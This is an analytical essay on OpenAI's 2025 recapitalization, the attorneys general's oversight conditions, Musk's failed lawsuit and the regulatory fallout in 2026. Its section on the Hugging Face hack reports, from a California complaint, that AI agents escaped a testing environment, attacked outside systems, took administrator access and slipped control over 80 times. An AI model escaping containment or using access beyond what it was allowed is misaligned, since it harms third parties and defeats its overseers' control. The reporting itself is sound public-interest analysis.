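The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. The first chair under the new terms is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees and receives all the information its directors regularly get, but he has no duty to balance the stockholders' interests. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

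The nonprofit also gets access to the PBC's research, models, intellectual property and employees, partly for its charitable programs and partly because a board that supervises an AI company needs people who can examine the technology. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes in governance, so that she can object to them.

### What California's agreement contributed

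Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office and OpenAI signed. The two states negotiated together, and Not For Private Gain matches most of the memorandum's terms to paragraphs in Delaware's statement, so the memorandum is useful mainly for its detail.

The state's terms require 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs. If the two boards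 disagree about what resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the safety committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Without that contract, the committee would have to rely on the PBC to comply voluntarily, because the committee belongs to another corporation.

Bonta also obtained a commitment that both the nonprofit and the PBC would keep their headquarters in California, subject to their directors' legal duties. OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving the state if the restructuring failed, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Obsolete cites. Altman, however, said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued. A court in San Francisco will hear any disputes over the memorandum, which neither side can end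 alone.

### A profitable model that may be too dangerous

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that could earn $10 billion a year. It passes the company's risk tests, but the safety committee thinks it would make attacks on hospital computers much easier.

Under the December 2024 plan, the PBC's directors would have decided. They would have had to balance the $10 billion against the danger to patients and the company's stated public benefit, and could probably have defended either choice in court. The nonprofit could have complained and, with more than 2 percent of the stock, sued over the balancing, but it would have been unlikely to win. As of May 2025, according to Not For Private Gain, there was no reported case of stockholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

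If the nonprofit controlled an ordinary PBC, the directors would have the same duty to balance, but they would know that the nonprofit could fire them. The May letter perhaps underrates this threat. The law would usually allow the directors to delay the model, so the nonprofit could appoint people inclined to delay it. But the nonprofit could not order the delay itself, and it would have to be willing to replace a board in the middle of a dispute.

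Under the 2025 terms, the committee can stop the release. The $10 billion is not a legitimate reason for the committee or the PBC's directors to go ahead. If the committee allowed the release for the money, the attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors for failing in their duty.

The 2025 terms rule out stockholders' interests as a reason for releasing a dangerous model, but directors could still justify release on other grounds. The Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. A director could argue that delay would let a less careful company take the lead, and that the revenue would pay for safety research. An outsider would have difficulty telling whether the director believed this or just wanted the money.

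### Is the nonprofit really in control?

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, but still said the restructuring was contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kolter gave some evidence against his claim in 2026, when he testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

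The most serious problem is that the two boards were nearly identical. At closing, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit's directors are supposed to supervise the company and fire its board if necessary, so most of them would be supervising and firing themselves. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance." That is a good reason for the boards to share information, but Kolter's right to attend meetings already allows this without giving him a vote on both boards. The states required annual training for directors who serve on both, which may help those who mean well but will not do much about a director whose loyalty is to the company.

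The PBC must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who is independent. Obsolete notes that three of the directors OpenAI counts as independent, including Taylor, run businesses that use its products or stand to benefit from its success.

If the nonprofit's board is weak, the attorney general can step in. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap mattered less because the nonprofit's directors still owe a duty to the mission that the states can enforce. Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom." But she has less leverage than she did in 2024, when she could threaten to hold up a transaction that investors badly wanted. Now she would have to prove that directors broke a condition or a duty, perhaps in a technical dispute about a model's risks, and members of the public still cannot sue in her place.

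### Did the nonprofit get enough?

The conditions Delaware announced did not set the size of the nonprofit's stake, and the review did not preserve the profit caps. The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

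Press reports in January 2025 had suggested the nonprofit would get a stake of about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company, so the final terms were better. They are harder to compare with the old structure, under which the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2 percent in 2023, plus all profits above the caps. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, 2 percent would have been worth $10 billion. The nonprofit got a much larger share of the company, but gave up its claim to the profits above the caps, which would have been valuable if OpenAI became enormously successful.

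The caps were meant for the case in which OpenAI became enormously successful. On assumptions that Obsolete takes from the economist Anton Korinek, AGI could make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, and under the caps nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any dilution. The exchange looks generous to the nonprofit if such outcomes are very unlikely. But as Obsolete points out, the caps affect investors only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors who pressed to remove them presumably thought that was possible. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the old caps or the warrant for outsiders to determine whether the exchange was generous. The warrant could also tempt the nonprofit to favor rapid growth when its safety committee should be cautious.

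Weissman had estimated in October 2024 that a buyer would owe the nonprofit at least $30 billion for control, The Markup (2025) reported. When the petitioners made a similar demand, OpenAI's lawyers replied that nothing was due because control was not changing hands. That answer is fair if the nonprofit's control is real, but if Weissman is right that it is illusory, the nonprofit has lost something valuable without payment.

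Public Citizen wanted an independent charity to take over the nonprofit's assets, and the California petitioners had asked for something similar. They pointed to the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and the proceeds went to charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those cases rested on statutes about health facilities, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting. An independent charity would be free of divided loyalties but unable to stop a model's release. *Not for Private Gain* called for the nonprofit to keep that power, so OpenAI's critics were making incompatible requests to the attorneys general.

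The review took more than a year. One of Musk's lawyers called the result a "hastily arranged deal," which is wrong about the review but closer to the truth about the final paperwork. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, and Bonta's office signed two weeks later, before the contracts on the safety committee's approval right and the nonprofit's access to technology were in place.

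## How has the states' authority been used and contested since the deal?

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025, while Musk's lawsuit was pending. The next day, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI countered that Musk was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general who had approved the deal, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*.

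Each side was partly right. The Delaware Department of Justice announced a Statement of No Objection, which did not have the force of a court ruling, so "approved" is too strong a word for what Jennings did. If Altman and Brockman had deceived Musk to get his donations, they had wronged him personally, and she could not forgive them on his behalf. But the decision to ask a judge to undo the deal for the public's benefit belonged mainly to the attorneys general, and under *Oberly* an attorney general who leaves a deal unchallenged in effect ratifies it.

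In her 2024 brief, Jennings had described her office as well placed to judge what would serve the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI went further, arguing that Musk should not be able to get a different judgment from a federal court now that she and Bonta had made theirs.

In a motion filed eleven days before the deal closed, OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk could not enforce a charitable trust at all. It said that he had not made the cash donations himself, and that he would have lacked standing even if he had. The case survived, and by April 2026 four of Musk's original 26 claims against OpenAI were set for trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

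### Who would get the money?

In January 2026 Musk asked the court to order disgorgement if he won, meaning that the defendants would hand over what they had gained by wrongdoing. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. In a filing that April, OpenAI (2026) put the result at more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would have to pay to Musk personally. Although the lawsuit was about protecting the charity, this payment could have taken most of its wealth.

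On April 6, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware urging them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon said Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit "for his personal gain." OpenAI had called Musk's own letter to the same two officials "lawfare." Attorneys general enforce both charity law, which covers attempts to seize a charity, and antitrust law, which normally covers anti-competitive behavior.

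The next day Musk changed his request. He now wanted the court to:

- return all "ill-gotten gains", including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit;
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- order OpenAI to keep its original charter commitments, with the judge supervising future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions;
- unwind the October 2025 recapitalization.

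Toberoff told The Wall Street Journal that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself." This made Musk's case more appealing, but it also put him in the attorneys general's role. A derivative claim seeks to recover money for a corporation. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed Musk's derivative claims in May 2025 because he lacked standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and OpenAI relied on that ruling in its April 10 response. Its lawyers also pointed out that under California law only a director, a minimum number of a nonprofit's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. They argued that supervision by the judge would displace the two attorneys general, who had spent more than a year on their review and still had jurisdiction over the nonprofit.

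Musk had no good way to seek money in the case. Any award to him personally would come from the charity he said others had robbed. To seek money on the charity's behalf, he needed standing that the judge had denied him, and Bonta had already refused him relator status.

Musk's earlier arguments further weakened his position. When he sought the preliminary injunction, his lawyers told the judge that OpenAI might never get proper approval from the attorneys general, and that she should step in "absent such approval." OpenAI's lawyers replied that the finished deal met Musk's own condition, and that he had learned of its terms in September 2025 but had not tried to stop it from closing. In March 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer had asked the judge to exclude documents about the states' review, saying that the attorneys general's part in the deal had "nothing to do with the issues in the case."

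Musk's inconsistency, which OpenAI correctly pointed out, is not evidence that the states negotiated a good deal for the charity.

### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year statute of limitations and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

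Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors found both the charitable trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim were filed too late. They therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach. They also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival.

Musk sued in August 2024, so a three-year limit would bar his claims only if it started running before August 2021. His own side had helped steer the case toward events that old. David Schizer, his expert on nonprofits, had testified that the 2025 transaction concerned him less than earlier restructurings did. That made the states' review look irrelevant, but it also made the case more vulnerable to a time limit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which is what his lawyers had said in January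 2025 about Delaware's interest in OpenAI.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune reported.

Those remarks concerned timing, not the attorneys general, so OpenAI won without the court endorsing its "usurp" argument. The verdict also did not establish that the recapitalization was lawful. Neither state was suing, and the finding that Musk waited too long did not address what Jennings or Bonta could have proved.

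### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, two months after the verdict, regulators gained a new reason to investigate OpenAI. AI agents running on its experimental models got out of a testing environment and onto the internet, where they attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

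Forty-two attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena about the hack under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The subpoena covered the OpenAI Foundation as well as the companies beneath it, but Alabama didn't need authority over charities to issue it. Most other states could probably do something similar.

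*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Jennings's department had also acted, serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Such a subpoena compels a company to provide evidence but does not accuse it of breaking the law.

An attorney general can investigate under charity law or consumer law, which raise different questions. As the charity's supervisor, Jennings could ask what the Safety and Security Committee knew about the tests and whether it had demanded stronger containment. She could also ask whether the PBC's directors let commercial pressure influence a safety decision, since the 2025 conditions allow them to consider only the mission. Under consumer law, she would ask what OpenAI had told customers about its safeguards and whether those statements were true. Alabama can also ask what OpenAI told customers, but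 it has no comparable agreement for holding the directors to the mission.

The subpoena could be based on either power or both. It shows that Jennings was still watching OpenAI a year after the deal, but does not establish that she was enforcing the deal's conditions.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta went further. His office opened an investigation in September 2026 and had served its own subpoena by the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in state court in San Francisco, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*.

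He sued under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and lets the state seek civil penalties. He also sued under public nuisance law, which covers conditions that harm a whole community, such as a polluted river, and lets a court order whoever is responsible to end them.

In the deception claim, Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out or removed protections from models in testing. They also allege that for weeks before the hack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarizes the case as one about deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk.

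To support its nuisance claim, the state needs to show a danger wider than one attack on one company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorized access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health records. In another incident, swarms of agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that number is right, OpenAI will have trouble presenting the Hugging Face attack as an isolated accident.

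Neither of these laws is about charities. Bonta's lawyers cite no charity statute on the first page of the complaint, and they don't mention the 2025 memorandum in the opening paragraphs, where they set out their case. In September 2025, he and Jennings had told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. A year later, with a much clearer safety failure to work with, Bonta chose laws that apply to any business.

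He had practical reasons to do so. Under consumer law, he can sue the PBC directly, seek penalties and build much of his case from OpenAI's public statements and security records. Under charity law, he would probably have to show that the nonprofit's directors breached their duty, even though the PBC's staff ran the tests. He would also have to explain what the directors should have done differently, which is harder than showing that a public statement was false.

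Bonta's choice of defendants is somewhat awkward because his office is supposed to protect the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalty on the Foundation would come out of them. A penalty on the PBC would affect the Foundation less directly, by slightly lowering the value of its shares.

The lawsuit also raises doubts about how much information the memorandum gives the state. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. They say it answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If the memorandum's quarterly meetings with PBC executives took place, they evidently did not give his staff what they needed. The right to meet executives may yield little information when the company's lawyers expect a lawsuit.

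### The Delaware election

Jennings was running for a third term, and her handling of OpenAI became an issue in the Democratic primary. In August 2026, a group called the Statehouse Fund began a $500,000 campaign supporting her. It had just received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national group that had received $40 million from OpenAI's rival Anthropic since February, according to *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG* (Baker, 2026). Jennings's own campaign had spent or still held about $475,000 for the year, and that of her main challenger, the civil rights lawyer Dwayne Bensing, about $125,000.

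Bensing said the money showed Jennings "cozying up" to the companies she should be regulating. Her campaign manager, Carter Gramiak, called the Statehouse Fund "a pro-regulation group" and said it probably supported her because she wanted guardrails around AI. Anthropic said its donations were for education and policy advocacy and could not be used to influence any candidate's election.

Baker describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competitors with different goals for state regulation, whereas Bensing's criticism treats AI companies as if they all wanted the same thing from Jennings. Money linked to Anthropic is therefore a poor reason to expect her to go easy on OpenAI. A more reasonable worry is that she might be tough on OpenAI to please Anthropic. But the hack is enough to explain her subpoena, since Alabama and California had already sent theirs.

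Another Jennings supporter, Wilmington lawyer Michael Houghton, gave $246,000 to a separate political committee and had done legal work for OpenAI. He said that the work was limited, that he had no part in OpenAI's negotiations with Jennings, and that the company had given the committee nothing.

When Baker asked for an example of her record on AI, Gramiak pointed to the restructuring. He said that OpenAI's legal duties as a PBC now guaranteed safety and that a nonprofit still oversaw the company. "That doesn't happen without her," he said. Bensing replied that the new structure was less safe than the old one.

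Jennings did get better terms than OpenAI proposed in December 2024, but Bensing was comparing the deal with the original structure, in which the mission came first in every decision. Gramiak's word "guarantees" is hard to defend on either comparison, because the conditions limit the reasons directors can consider but cannot make a testing environment secure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months before Gramiak spoke.

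Jennings won the September primary easily, as Bouthier (2026) reported in *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*. On November 3, the day after news of her subpoena, Democrats won every statewide office in Delaware, including hers, as Baker (2026) reported in *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*. These results are weak evidence of public approval of the OpenAI deal, since the Statehouse Fund's ads were about her lawsuits against the Trump administration and do not appear to have mentioned AI. Patty Rickman, the third candidate in the primary, thought the argument over AI money was a distraction from everyday problems, and noted that a tornado had recently hit Dover.
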